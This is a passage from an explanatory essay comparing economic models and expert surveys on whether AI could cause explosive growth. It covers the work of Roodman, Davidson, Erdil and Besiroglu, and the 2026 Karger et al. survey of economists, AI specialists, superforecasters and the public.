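| 6th | 2.9 | 54 | 30% |
| All later doublings | 6.2 | 61 | No limit |

The total time is 1/(B × starting growth rate), or 1/(0.55 × 0.03).

Roodman adds random shocks with a method from financial mathematics:

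dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

The first term is the expected change in output over a very short time dt. In the second, dW is a random shock and σ sets the typical size of the shocks. Roodman chose this form for the second term because it makes the equation solvable, so the model may overstate or understate how random history has been. A shock that lowers output also slows later growth, so its effects last. In Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), an account for general readers, one simulated history explodes by 3000 BCE and others still haven't exploded by 5000 CE.

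Roodman's fitted model gives a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that output never explodes from its 2019 level, though he had hoped that randomness would make an explosion possible but not inevitable. The median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years (95% range). Davidson used the same model to estimate when growth would first exceed 30%, and got a median of 2043 and an 80% range of 2034 to 2065.

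The median takeoff date is fairly stable when the data change. Cutting the oldest output figures by almost two-thirds, and later ones by less, moves it from 2047 to 2050. Starting the record a million years ago gives 2041 if the figures after 1950 are ten-yearly and 2060 if they are annual. But in the version with annual figures, early humans have a 98% chance of never reaching a takeoff, so one equation probably cannot describe such a long period.

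Roodman does not expect infinite output, because innovations take time to spread and production needs energy and natural resources. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest and could collapse as well as boom.

### The poor fit to recent decades

Roodman's model predicts the last two centuries poorly. When Roodman estimated it for each date using only earlier data, actual output was above the 90th percentile of the forecast in 1820, 1870 and 1913. Since 1990, output has been in the lower part of the forecast distribution. Davidson calculates that the model's median growth rate for 2019 was 7.1%, about twice the actual average of the previous two decades.

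This error explains much of why the model forecasts an explosion so soon. With growth of 7.1% in 2019, the formula above gives infinite output in 2045. With growth of 3.5%, the date would be 2071. Roodman's model treats the slow growth of recent decades as temporary bad luck, so it forecasts a return to the much faster rate it predicts for an economy of today's size.

Davidson built a simpler model that starts from the actual growth rate. It divides history into periods in which output rose by a factor of 1.6 and records how the growth rate changed from each period to the next. To make a forecast, a computer picks one of these past changes at random, applies it to the current growth rate, and repeats. Recent changes are more likely to be picked than ancient ones.

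This model gives a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2036, 50% by 2093 and 70% by 2200, and a 15% chance that it never happens. Davidson trusts it more than Roodman's but thinks it overcorrects, because one slow period lowers growth in every later period. Both models also extend a pattern of acceleration that seems to have stopped in the richest countries more than a century ago.

### Gradual acceleration or a few jumps

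The same history could have been a few jumps instead of a gradual acceleration. In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson modelled world output as a sequence of growth modes, such as hunting, farming and industry. Roodman explains that each mode in Hanson's model grows at a constant rate, and that a faster one can start so small that nobody notices it for a very long time. Eventually it outgrows the others and the whole economy speeds up.

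Hanson used the size and timing of past jumps to estimate the next one. According to Davidson, Hanson tentatively predicted a new growth mode by 2100 in which output doubles every two weeks or less. Two or three earlier jumps are a very weak basis for such a specific forecast. But anyone who accepts this account of the past and still rules out explosive growth needs a reason to think there will be no more jumps.

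The data are too poor to show which account is right. Roodman used error ranges of ±100% for 10,000 BCE, ±75% for 1 CE and ±25% for 1700, and filled gaps in the income figures before 1500 by assuming that income rose in step with population. Davidson accepts that growth may have been constant from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE and then increased once, over several centuries. Roodman's test of shrinking or enlarging the old figures would not reveal such a pattern, because it barely changes the overall shape of the curve.

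Some separate evidence favours gradual acceleration. Davidson cites a 1993 study in which the economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had no contact with each other for thousands of years: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the most populous region should have developed the best technology. The regions' ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, which would happen by chance one time in 120. However, the larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, so population may not be the cause.

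Comparing past and future accelerations as ratios is also questionable. Growth rose tenfold when it went from 0.3% to 3%, so a rise to 30% can look like a repeat. But the earlier rise was less than three percentage points, and the next would be 27. The ratio also depends on ancient growth rates, which are poorly known. Still, as Davidson points out, anyone in 1400 or 1900 who ruled out growth far above the previous range would have been wrong.

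### Why higher output can lead to faster growth

Whether growth will accelerate again depends on what made it accelerate before. Davidson's explanation starts with the fact that everyone can use the same idea at once, while only one person can use a particular tool at a time. An economy with twice as many workers and machines can therefore produce twice as much without any new ideas. If better technology also makes every worker and machine twice as productive, output quadruples.

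Roodman gives an example of an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output in the first generation. Reinvesting that output adds one unit to each input, doubling the inputs and raising output to 2 × 2 = 4. Reinvesting those four units brings each input to six and output to 6 × 6 = 36. A third round brings each input to 42 units and output to 1,764. Output rises fourfold, then ninefold, then 49-fold.

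For most of history, higher output led to more people. Better farming fed a larger population, which had more ideas, and those ideas improved farming again. From about 1880, people in richer countries had fewer children as their incomes rose. New ideas then made people richer without increasing their number, and growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating.

According to semi-endogenous theories, growth remained steady because the number of researchers kept rising while each further improvement took more research. Davidson gives these theories about a 75% chance of being the right explanation for modern growth. They imply that income per person will grow more slowly as population growth declines.

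Another possible reason growth stopped accelerating is that useful ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century. Davidson tested this with several growth models and found that growth would have kept accelerating if population had continued to rise with output, even with ideas as hard to find as they were. Davidson also found that lower birth rates would have ended the acceleration even if ideas had been easier to find. This favours the population explanation only if the models are roughly right, and Davidson considers the evidence for them mixed.

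### How AI could restart the acceleration

If AI could do nearly all human work, higher output would again lead to more workers. The extra output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and raise output further. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give a condition for growth to accelerate in such an economy. Their model is

Y = AK^β

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) I^λ

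where A is productivity, K is capital, including the machines that do the work, and I is spending on research. β measures how much output rises with capital, φ measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much extra spending speeds up research. Growth accelerates if

λ/φ + β > 1.

Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of 0.32 for λ/φ from a well-known study of US research productivity. If output doubles, capital and research spending can double too. Doubling research eventually multiplies productivity by 2^0.32, or about 1.25. If β is 1, doubling the number of machines also doubles production, so output grows to about 2.5 times its previous level. Each doubling of output can therefore lead to more than another doubling, even though ideas keep getting harder to find. The condition holds whenever β is above 0.68, so it can be met even if scarce land or energy holds back production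 somewhat.

Today's economy is far from this point. In a similar model in which people still do part of the work, Davidson finds that growth accelerates without limit only if capital's share of income exceeds 75%, and that share is currently about 40%.

Explosive growth may not even require new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu also consider an economy with fixed technology that can build AI workers as productive as the average American worker. Growth exceeds 30% a year if

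cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. From hardware prices in 2023 and an estimate of the human brain's computing power, they put the cost at about $15,000. The economy would then have to save 20% of its output, which many countries have done.

This result is very sensitive to the cost of an AI worker. At $150,000 per worker, the economy would have to save everything it produced, while at $1,500 it would have to save only 4%. The estimate of $15,000 assumes software as efficient as the human brain, and covers computing and electricity but not the robots needed for physical work. The calculation shows that explosive growth is possible without implausible rates of saving, but not that it is likely.

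### Tasks that resist automation

These calculations assume that machines can do all the work. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones have modelled an economy in which every task is essential and AI can do only some of them. Fast progress in some tasks makes their products cheap, so those tasks become a smaller part of the economy. The tasks that improve slowly then limit overall growth. Economists call this a Baumol effect. Farms, for example, have become vastly more productive but now account for only a small share of rich countries' output.

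The table shows an extreme case in which AI does some tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost while people do the rest as before. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If AI does a share f of the tasks, output rises by a factor of (1 − f)^(−σ/(1−σ)).

| Share of tasks AI does | σ = 1/3 | σ = 1/2 | σ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
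| 90% | 3.2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 10 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

A decade of 30% growth would multiply output about 14 times. With an elasticity of one-half, unlimited AI labour in 90% of tasks would raise output by less than that if people stayed in their old tasks. If everyone whose work AI had taken over moved to the remaining tasks, output would rise another tenfold, but this would require nine-tenths of the workforce to change jobs within ten years.

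Partial automation could therefore cause a burst of explosive growth, but growth would later fall back unless AI took over the remaining tasks too. Davidson thinks AI might eventually do every essential task, or firms might reorganise their work to avoid the tasks it can't do. Customers may still want a person for some services, such as personal care. Erdil and Besiroglu give this objection little weight because they think it may underestimate an AI that is as flexible as a person.

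Past automation did not speed up growth in the leading economies, which gives some support to the sceptics. The economist William Nordhaus devised seven tests of whether information technology was moving the US economy towards explosive growth. Five suggested that it wasn't, and two suggested that it was, but so slowly that explosive growth would not arrive until around 2100. The data end in 2014, so the tests cannot detect any effect of more recent AI.

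### Energy, delays and regulation

Even with full automation, a scarce resource could keep growth below the explosive rate of 30% a year. In one of Davidson's models, technology improves at a fixed rate and the supply of land or energy is constant. If that resource accounts for 10% of production, the economy grows nine times as fast as technology improves, so explosive growth requires technology to improve by 3.3% a year. If it accounts for 20%, the multiple falls to four and the required rate rises to 7.5%. In a related model by Hanson, computers double in productivity every two years, and growth rises from 4.3% to 45% a year once they do all the work.

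Roodman simulated an economy that uses up a natural resource faster than the resource can recover. Output accelerates, then collapses as the resource runs down. The simulation leaves out how people would respond to scarcity, so it is of little use as a forecast, but it shows that a model with accelerating growth need not end in infinite output.

Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who cite physical limits rarely estimate how much growth those limits would allow. The complaint is fair, because a limit that allowed output to rise a hundredfold would rule out infinite output but not a decade of explosive growth.

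The objection that delays would limit growth is harder to dismiss. More AI systems could design more experiments, but a medical trial may still have to follow patients for years, and large factories take time to build. Rapid progress would also make new equipment obsolete within a few years, which would discourage investment and give the equipment's owners a reason to oppose further change. Davidson points out that large economies have grown by 10% a year and some businesses by 30%. But those economies were mostly adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, and a growing business can hire workers and buy equipment from the rest of the economy.

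Governments could also restrict AI. Erdil and Besiroglu think that regulation could prevent explosive growth, but that doing so would probably require lasting global coordination, because countries would have strong incentives to use AI and the cost of developing it is falling. Davidson argues that one country without such restrictions would be enough for explosive growth to occur.

If only one country allowed explosive growth, the time before world output also grew explosively would depend on that country's size. Suppose it started with 2% of world output and grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 2%. It would produce half of world output after 16 years and 90% after 25. Restrictions everywhere else would therefore delay explosive growth in world output by a couple of decades, unless other countries could stop the fast-growing one or cut off its supplies.

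### Estimates of the probability by 2100

Davidson's main report puts the probability of explosive growth this century above 10%. It multiplies the chance that sufficiently capable AI arrives in time (more than 30%) by the chance that this AI then causes explosive growth (more than one-third). An appendix gives more specific estimates for growth in world GDP per capita.

| Growth over the rest of the century | Davidson's probability |
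|---|---|
| Above 30% a year for more than ten years | 30% |
| Above 5% a year for more than 20 years, but never explosive | 8% |
| Between 1.5% and 5% a year on average | 25% |
| Below 1.5% a year on average | 40% |

The figures add up to more than 100% because of rounding. Davidson says he could have put the 30% as low as 15% or as high as 60% on a different day. Erdil and Besiroglu describe the 30% as conditional on the development of advanced AI, but in Davidson's appendix it is the overall probability.

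The normal curve from the survey by Christensen and colleagues gives about a 70% chance of average growth between 1.5% and 5%, compared with Davidson's 25%. Davidson gives more probability to both slow and explosive growth. He expects growth in income per person to decline without a breakthrough in AI, because slower population growth would mean fewer new researchers.

Davidson does not treat econometric forecasts as strong evidence against explosive growth, because their equations exclude an accelerating trend. A forecaster could add a parameter that allows growth to speed up or slow down and estimate it from the same data. Davidson suspects that such a model would still give explosive growth a small probability, but a larger one than existing models do.

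Davidson finds the survey of growth economists more compelling evidence against explosive growth than the other standard forecasts. But the survey adds little new evidence if the economists relied mainly on econometric forecasts.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century, but caution against high confidence in that estimate. They agree with Davidson that explosive growth is a serious possibility, but this is not fully independent evidence, because the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, supported their review and employed both Davidson and Roodman.

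Some assumptions behind these estimates are better supported than others. Economists have measured how quickly ideas become harder to find. Given those measurements, growth still accelerates in most of the models if machines replace all workers. No comparable evidence shows whether machines can replace people throughout an economy, or how fast the economy could then grow before something else held it back. Davidson puts the chance that a bottleneck would prevent 30% growth at less than 50%, but admits he spent very little time on the question.

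Davidson estimated when capable AI would arrive in 2021, before ChatGPT, and recent progress is a good reason to revise that estimate. But even if such AI were certain to arrive in time, the overall probability would be only one in three using Davidson's minimum estimate for the next step. Better AI alone does not show how quickly factories, power plants and laws could change.

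## Surveys that ask about AI and growth directly

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 560 people, including 69 economists, how fast the US economy would grow if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The economists and AI specialists expected growth of about 4% a year in the late 2040s, which is roughly the pace of 1951 to 1973 and far below the 30% a year that defines explosive growth. Neither of the surveys made for climate economics included a question like this.

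### Who took part

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Its organisers came from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. One organiser, Phil Trammell, had earlier co-written a review of theories in which AI causes explosive growth.

Besides the economists, the final sample included 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. About half of the AI specialists worked at AI companies and the rest at policy institutes. Superforecasters have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, but mostly on geopolitical questions, so their skill may not carry over to forecasting economic growth 25 years ahead.

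The survey took eight hours on average, and experts received $100 an hour. Only 3% of the 4,866 experts the team contacted completed it. The team invited Nobel laureates and other well-known economists, but only two of them are in the final sample. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited.

To correct for this, Karger and colleagues gave more weight to economists from under-represented regions and levels of experience. This lowered the economists' central growth forecast for the late 2040s under rapid AI progress from 4.0% to 3.5%. This kind of weighting can't show whether economists who agree to spend a day thinking about AI differ from those who decline.

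### Three levels of AI progress

Respondents first gave probabilities for three scenarios, each describing what AI can do at the end of 2030.

In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that would take up to five days, and robot taxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid scenario, AI programs at least as well as any freelance programmer, runs companies as well as highly competent chief executives, and does years of research in months or even days. Robots can do housework in any home and the full range of factory tasks.

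A capability counts only if AI can do the task about as reliably as a human professional and at no greater cost. The scenarios do not specify how widely people use the technology.

The table gives each group's average probabilities.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI specialists | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
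| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

These are probabilities that a panel of experts, looking back at the end of 2030, would most often choose that scenario as the best match. AI could therefore fall short of the rapid description and still count as rapid. Respondents were also shown the same earlier expert panel's answers, about 30%, 48% and 22%, which may have made the groups' answers more alike.

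### Growth with and without rapid progress

Respondents then forecast the average yearly growth of US GDP from 2025 to 2029 and from 2045 to 2049. They gave one unconditional forecast, which allows for all the ways AI might develop, and one for each scenario. For the unconditional forecast and the rapid scenario, they also gave 10th and 90th percentiles. The next table shows the median answers in percent a year, with those for the 10th and 90th percentiles in brackets.

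| Group | Unconditional, 2025–2029 | Rapid, 2025–2029 | Unconditional, 2045–2049 | Rapid, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 (1.0 to 4.0) | 3.3 (1.2 to 5.5) | 2.5 (0.4 to 5.0) | 3.5 (1.0 to 7.0) |
| AI specialists | 2.5 (1.2 to 4.4) | 3.7 (2.2 to 6.5) | 3.0 (1.2 to 5.3) | 5.3 (2.3 to 9.3) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 (1.0 to 4.0) | 3.7 (2.0 to 6.0) | 2.5 (1.0 to 5.0) | 4.0 (1.0 to 7.0) |
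| General public | 2.4 (1.0 to 3.9) | 3.5 (2.0 to 6.0) | 3.0 (1.0 to 5.0) | 4.5 (2.5 to 7.1) |

The economists' unconditional forecast of 2.5% is higher than most official and private ones. Karger and colleagues put the typical baseline at 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Only one of the nine forecasts they collected for 2025–2029 was above 2.5%, the White House budget office's 2.8%. So either the economists expected AI to raise growth, or they were more optimistic than official forecasters for other reasons.

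Their growth forecast for the late 2040s is one percentage point higher if AI progress is rapid. If growth rose steadily to that level, the US economy would reach $54.7 trillion in 2050, 25% more than the $43.7 trillion implied by the unconditional forecast. The figure of about 4% in the paper's abstract is the median for economists and AI specialists combined.

The economists also expected a fall in the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The rate was about 62% at the time of the survey. Without assuming a particular pace of AI progress, they expected it to fall to 58.3% by 2050. They forecast 59.2% with slow progress and 55% with rapid progress. Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point difference between the slow and rapid forecasts to AI. This is about 11 million people, which they round down to 10 million.

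Fewer workers produce less output, other things being equal, which partly explains the modest growth forecast. In the rapid scenario, the economists expected output per hour of work to grow by 4.0% a year in the late 2040s, faster than output itself.

The forecasts for 2045–2049 are a better guide than those for 2025–2029 to what respondents thought the AI in the rapid scenario would do. That scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, a year after the earlier period ends. The earlier period also includes 2025, which was nearly over when the survey began.

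### The chance of growth above 10%

The median answer barely reflects people who expect something very different, so Karger and colleagues also fitted a normal curve to each person's three percentiles and averaged the resulting probabilities. With this method, the economists' combined 90th percentile for the late 2040s in the rapid scenario was 8.4%, compared with 7.0% for the median answer. The table shows the share of each group's combined distribution above 10%.

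| Group | Chance of growth above 10% in 2045–2049, rapid scenario | Unconditional chance |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| AI specialists | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| Superforecasters | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| General public | 7.4% | 0.8% |

The unconditional chances are probably too low. The AI specialists gave the rapid scenario a 16.1% probability and, if that scenario happened, a 10.4% chance of growth above 10%. Multiplying the two gives 1.7%, which is more than their unconditional 1.4% even before counting any chance of such growth in the other scenarios. The superforecasters' and the public's answers have the same problem.

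The normal curve is a likely cause, because it fits lopsided answers badly. A quarter of the AI specialists gave an unconditional 90th percentile of 10% growth or more. Their answers alone would bring the chance the whole group gives to such growth to about 2.5%.

Some respondents forecast even faster growth in the rapid scenario. A quarter of the AI specialists put their central forecast for the late 2040s at 10% or higher, and a quarter gave at least a one-in-ten chance of growth of about 16% or more. For the economists, these thresholds were 4.5% and 10%.

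Karger and colleagues did not ask for the probability of 30% growth. They flagged any central forecast above 30% or below −2% as a possible typing error and asked the experts and superforecasters to check it, though respondents could keep their answers. None of the four groups forecast anything close to the tenfold acceleration that Davidson considered.

The two forecast periods leave a gap of 15 years. If output grew by 30% a year from 2032 to 2041 and then returned to normal, an accurate forecaster would give an ordinary growth rate for both periods. One economist on the panel made a similar point, that growth in the late 2040s would be much lower if industries finished adopting AI by 2045 than if they were still adopting it. The survey is therefore better evidence of whether people expect lasting fast growth than of whether they expect a burst.

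Some respondents gave extremely low answers. One superforecaster entered −100% as the 10th percentile, citing a 40% chance of human extinction if AI reached human-level general ability. Unlike the Resources for the Future team, Karger and colleagues kept such answers, which have little effect on a median.

### Why the economists expected so little acceleration

The economists explained their forecasts in writing. The most common reason they gave for expecting modest growth was that new technologies take a long time to spread. One noted that the median manufacturing company took 50 years to switch to electricity, but expected AI to spread faster. Others mentioned an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary for general readers, several economists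 doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has.

Slow adoption is a convincing reason to expect little change by 2030, but a less convincing one for the late 2040s, at least 15 years after AI reaches the level described in the rapid scenario. If adoption took two to four decades, as it did for earlier technologies, AI's effect on growth could be strongest in those years.

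Another economist argued that AI would raise the level of output, mostly within 25 years. A technology that makes the economy 50% larger over 20 years adds about two percentage points to annual growth during that time and nothing afterwards. In the models where growth accelerates, AI's contribution continues because AI also does research. Many of the economists mentioned faster research as a possible source of growth, but most evidently did not expect it to cause a lasting acceleration.

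Part of the effect might not appear in GDP. One economist pointed out that many uses of chatbots involve no payment, and that cheaper medical diagnoses could reduce the measured output of medicine. The same economist expected growing inequality to limit what people could buy.

The respondents with the highest forecasts put more weight on scientific breakthroughs. One economist, who expected 4% growth even in 2025–2029, thought growth could not stay above about 20% because of natural resources, politics and people's limited capacity to consume. Another entered 20% as a best case for the late 2040s and called it "material utopia for all".

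Economists who expected fast growth also expected fewer people to work. Among those who forecast growth of at least 5% for 2025–2029 in the rapid scenario, the median forecast for labour force participation in 2050 was 46.6%, compared with 58% among the others. This fits the theories of explosive growth, which depend on machines replacing workers.

Karger and colleagues suggest that their survey may have lowered the forecasts by showing charts of past growth next to the questions. The survey by Christensen and colleagues had the same weakness. But Karger's respondents had also just read a detailed description of extremely capable AI, so it is harder to argue that their forecasts were low because nobody had prompted them to think about it.

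### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

In a 2025 review of growth forecasts, the economist Tom Cunningham concluded that forecasters disagree "about the AI, not about the economics". If he is right, people who expect explosive growth and people who don't would mostly agree if they knew how capable AI would become. Karger and colleagues tested this and concluded the opposite.

They divided the variance of the economists' combined growth forecast into four parts. Because respondents gave percentiles only for the unconditional and rapid forecasts, the analysis treats slow and moderate progress as a single scenario. Let Y be growth, R the scenario and I the economist. The total variance of Y is then

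E[V(Y | R, I)] + E[V(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + E[V(E[Y | R] | I)] + V(E[E[Y | R] | I])

where E is an average and V a variance. The table explains the four terms in order and gives their shares of the total.

| Source of variance | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
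| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about the scenarios' probabilities | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from individual economists' own uncertainty rather than from disagreement among them. A typical economist was very unsure about growth even after assuming a particular level of AI progress. About 98% of the disagreement concerns growth within a scenario, and 2% concerns how likely the scenarios are.

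The last share is small for a simple reason. With two scenarios, the fourth term equals

D² × V(p)

where D is the difference in average growth between the scenarios and p is the probability an economist gives to rapid progress. The published shares for 2025–2029 imply that D is about one percentage point and that the standard deviation of p is about eight points. Raising an economist's probability of rapid progress by eight points would therefore raise expected growth by less than 0.1 points.

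If these economists had believed that rapid progress would lift growth from 2% to 30%, the same eight-point difference would have changed expected growth by more than two points, so disagreement about AI would have mattered a great deal. The paper illustrates this with two imaginary forecasters. One expects 8% growth in the rapid scenario and gives that scenario a 40% probability, while the other expects 6% growth and gives it a 10% probability. The difference in probabilities accounts for more than three-quarters of their disagreement.

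The result therefore applies to a panel on which most people think even very capable AI would have a moderate effect on growth. Cunningham could still be right about the people with the most extreme views.

The method may also count some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. For example, two economists who both reject the rapid scenario may still disagree about whether AI progress will be slow or moderate. The effect is small, because the economists' median forecasts for those two scenarios were only 0.6 points apart in 2025–2029. By a rough calculation, this disagreement accounts for one or two of the 16.1 percentage points in the table.

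A bigger problem with the forecasts for the late 2040s is that the scenarios specify how capable AI is in 2030 but not over the following 15 years. One economist expected AI to reach the rapid level by 2050 in every scenario, while another thought its abilities would probably level off. If they forecast different growth rates for the same scenario, the difference may come from their views about AI after 2030, but the method attributes it to their views about economics.

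Karger and colleagues discuss a related difficulty. Each scenario combines intellectual and physical abilities, so respondents might have imagined different versions of rapid progress, for example with or without good robots. Respondents' written explanations suggest that those who departed from the scenarios mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

A simpler comparison supports the main finding for the near term. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-average probability had a median unconditional growth forecast of 2.6% for 2025–2029, compared with 2.2% for the others. When both groups assumed rapid progress, their median forecasts were 3.3% and 3.5%, respectively. Economists who thought powerful AI was likely evidently did not also tend to believe that it would greatly speed up growth.

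### A second panel in February 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys a group of experts repeatedly over three years. Between February 9 and March 2, 2026, its members answered a shorter version of the same survey. LEAP has more AI specialists than the main survey and includes computer scientists. The table compares median answers; growth forecasts for 2045–2049 are in percent a year.

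| Group | Probability of rapid progress, main survey | Same, LEAP | Growth with rapid progress, main survey | Same, LEAP | 90th percentile, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 20% | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.1 |
| AI specialists | 15% | 23% | 5.3 | 6.0 | 10.1 |
| Computer scientists | – | 15% | – | 5.5 | 9.8 |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 15% | 4.0 | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| General public | 19% | 20% | 4.5 | 5.0 | 8.0 |

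LEAP's economists thought rapid progress was twice as likely as the main survey's economists did, but the two groups' growth forecasts were similar. The main survey's economists had also forecast 4.0% before weighting, so the groups may not really differ. Half of LEAP's AI specialists gave at least a one-in-ten chance of growth above 10% in the rapid scenario, and a quarter gave a central forecast of 11% or more.

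Karger and colleagues take the higher probabilities in LEAP as early evidence that experts now expect faster AI progress, though they say the different mix of people could also explain them. The mix of people looks like the stronger explanation. The earlier panel whose answers appeared in the main survey had already given rapid progress an average probability of 22% in June 2025, so a median of 20% in February 2026 is not clearly an increase.

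LEAP can show changes of mind more directly by asking the same people the same question twice. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the first wave to do this. That wave repeated a question from summer 2025 and also asked when AI will reach human-level general ability.

Another wave asked about advanced economies as a group, which partly makes up for the main survey's focus on the United States. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts that rapid AI progress could double those economies' GDP growth. That effect is slightly larger than the main survey's economists expected for the United States, but far smaller than a tenfold acceleration. World growth could differ from both, since poorer countries might adopt AI more slowly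 or have more room to catch up.

AI has advanced quickly since these surveys closed, so the respondents might now think rapid progress more likely. But even if the main survey's economists became certain of the rapid scenario, their existing answers would imply only about a 5% chance of growth above 10% in the late 2040s. To give a higher chance, they would also have to change their minds about how such AI would affect the economy.

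### Economists' changing views and the range of opinion

Economists seem to be taking AI more seriously, particularly its effect on jobs. Semafor's *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (2026) notes that they had largely been sceptical about job losses. According to a press report quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), most economists still see little evidence that AI is disrupting the job market, but they have begun to consider that it could do so soon, and they worry that policymakers are not prepared. This shift does not imply that they now expect explosive growth.

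Earlier surveys rarely asked for growth rates, so they are hard to compare with this one. Karger and colleagues cite a 2025 Clark Center poll of leading US economists on whether AI would substantially raise growth over the next decade. Most agreed on the direction of the effect on productivity but were uncertain about its size. In a 2024 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues instead asked 2,778 AI researchers about AI's abilities. The researchers' median estimate for when AI would outperform people at all tasks was 2047, which falls in the middle of the economists' second forecast period.

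Individual researchers differ far more than the medians do. Daron Acemoglu, who was on the Resources for the Future panel, estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. He argued that most of the tasks AI can currently affect have low value or cannot yet be automated reliably. In the same year, Anton Korinek modelled an economy with AI that can do most people's work and found that productivity could grow by more than 18% a year, but that wages would collapse without redistribution.

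Acemoglu's and Korinek's estimates do not contradict each other, because they assume very different AI. Cunningham's explanation therefore accounts for much of the gap between them. It accounts less well for the survey's forecasts, because the economists were asked to assume AI much closer to Korinek's and still forecast growth closer to what Acemoglu's estimate would imply.

The heads of AI companies expect faster disruption than the panel did. In May 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that AI could push US unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. The panel's economists forecast 6% for 2030, even if AI progresses rapidly. By 2030 it should be clear which forecast was closer, long before anyone can check a forecast for the rest of the century.
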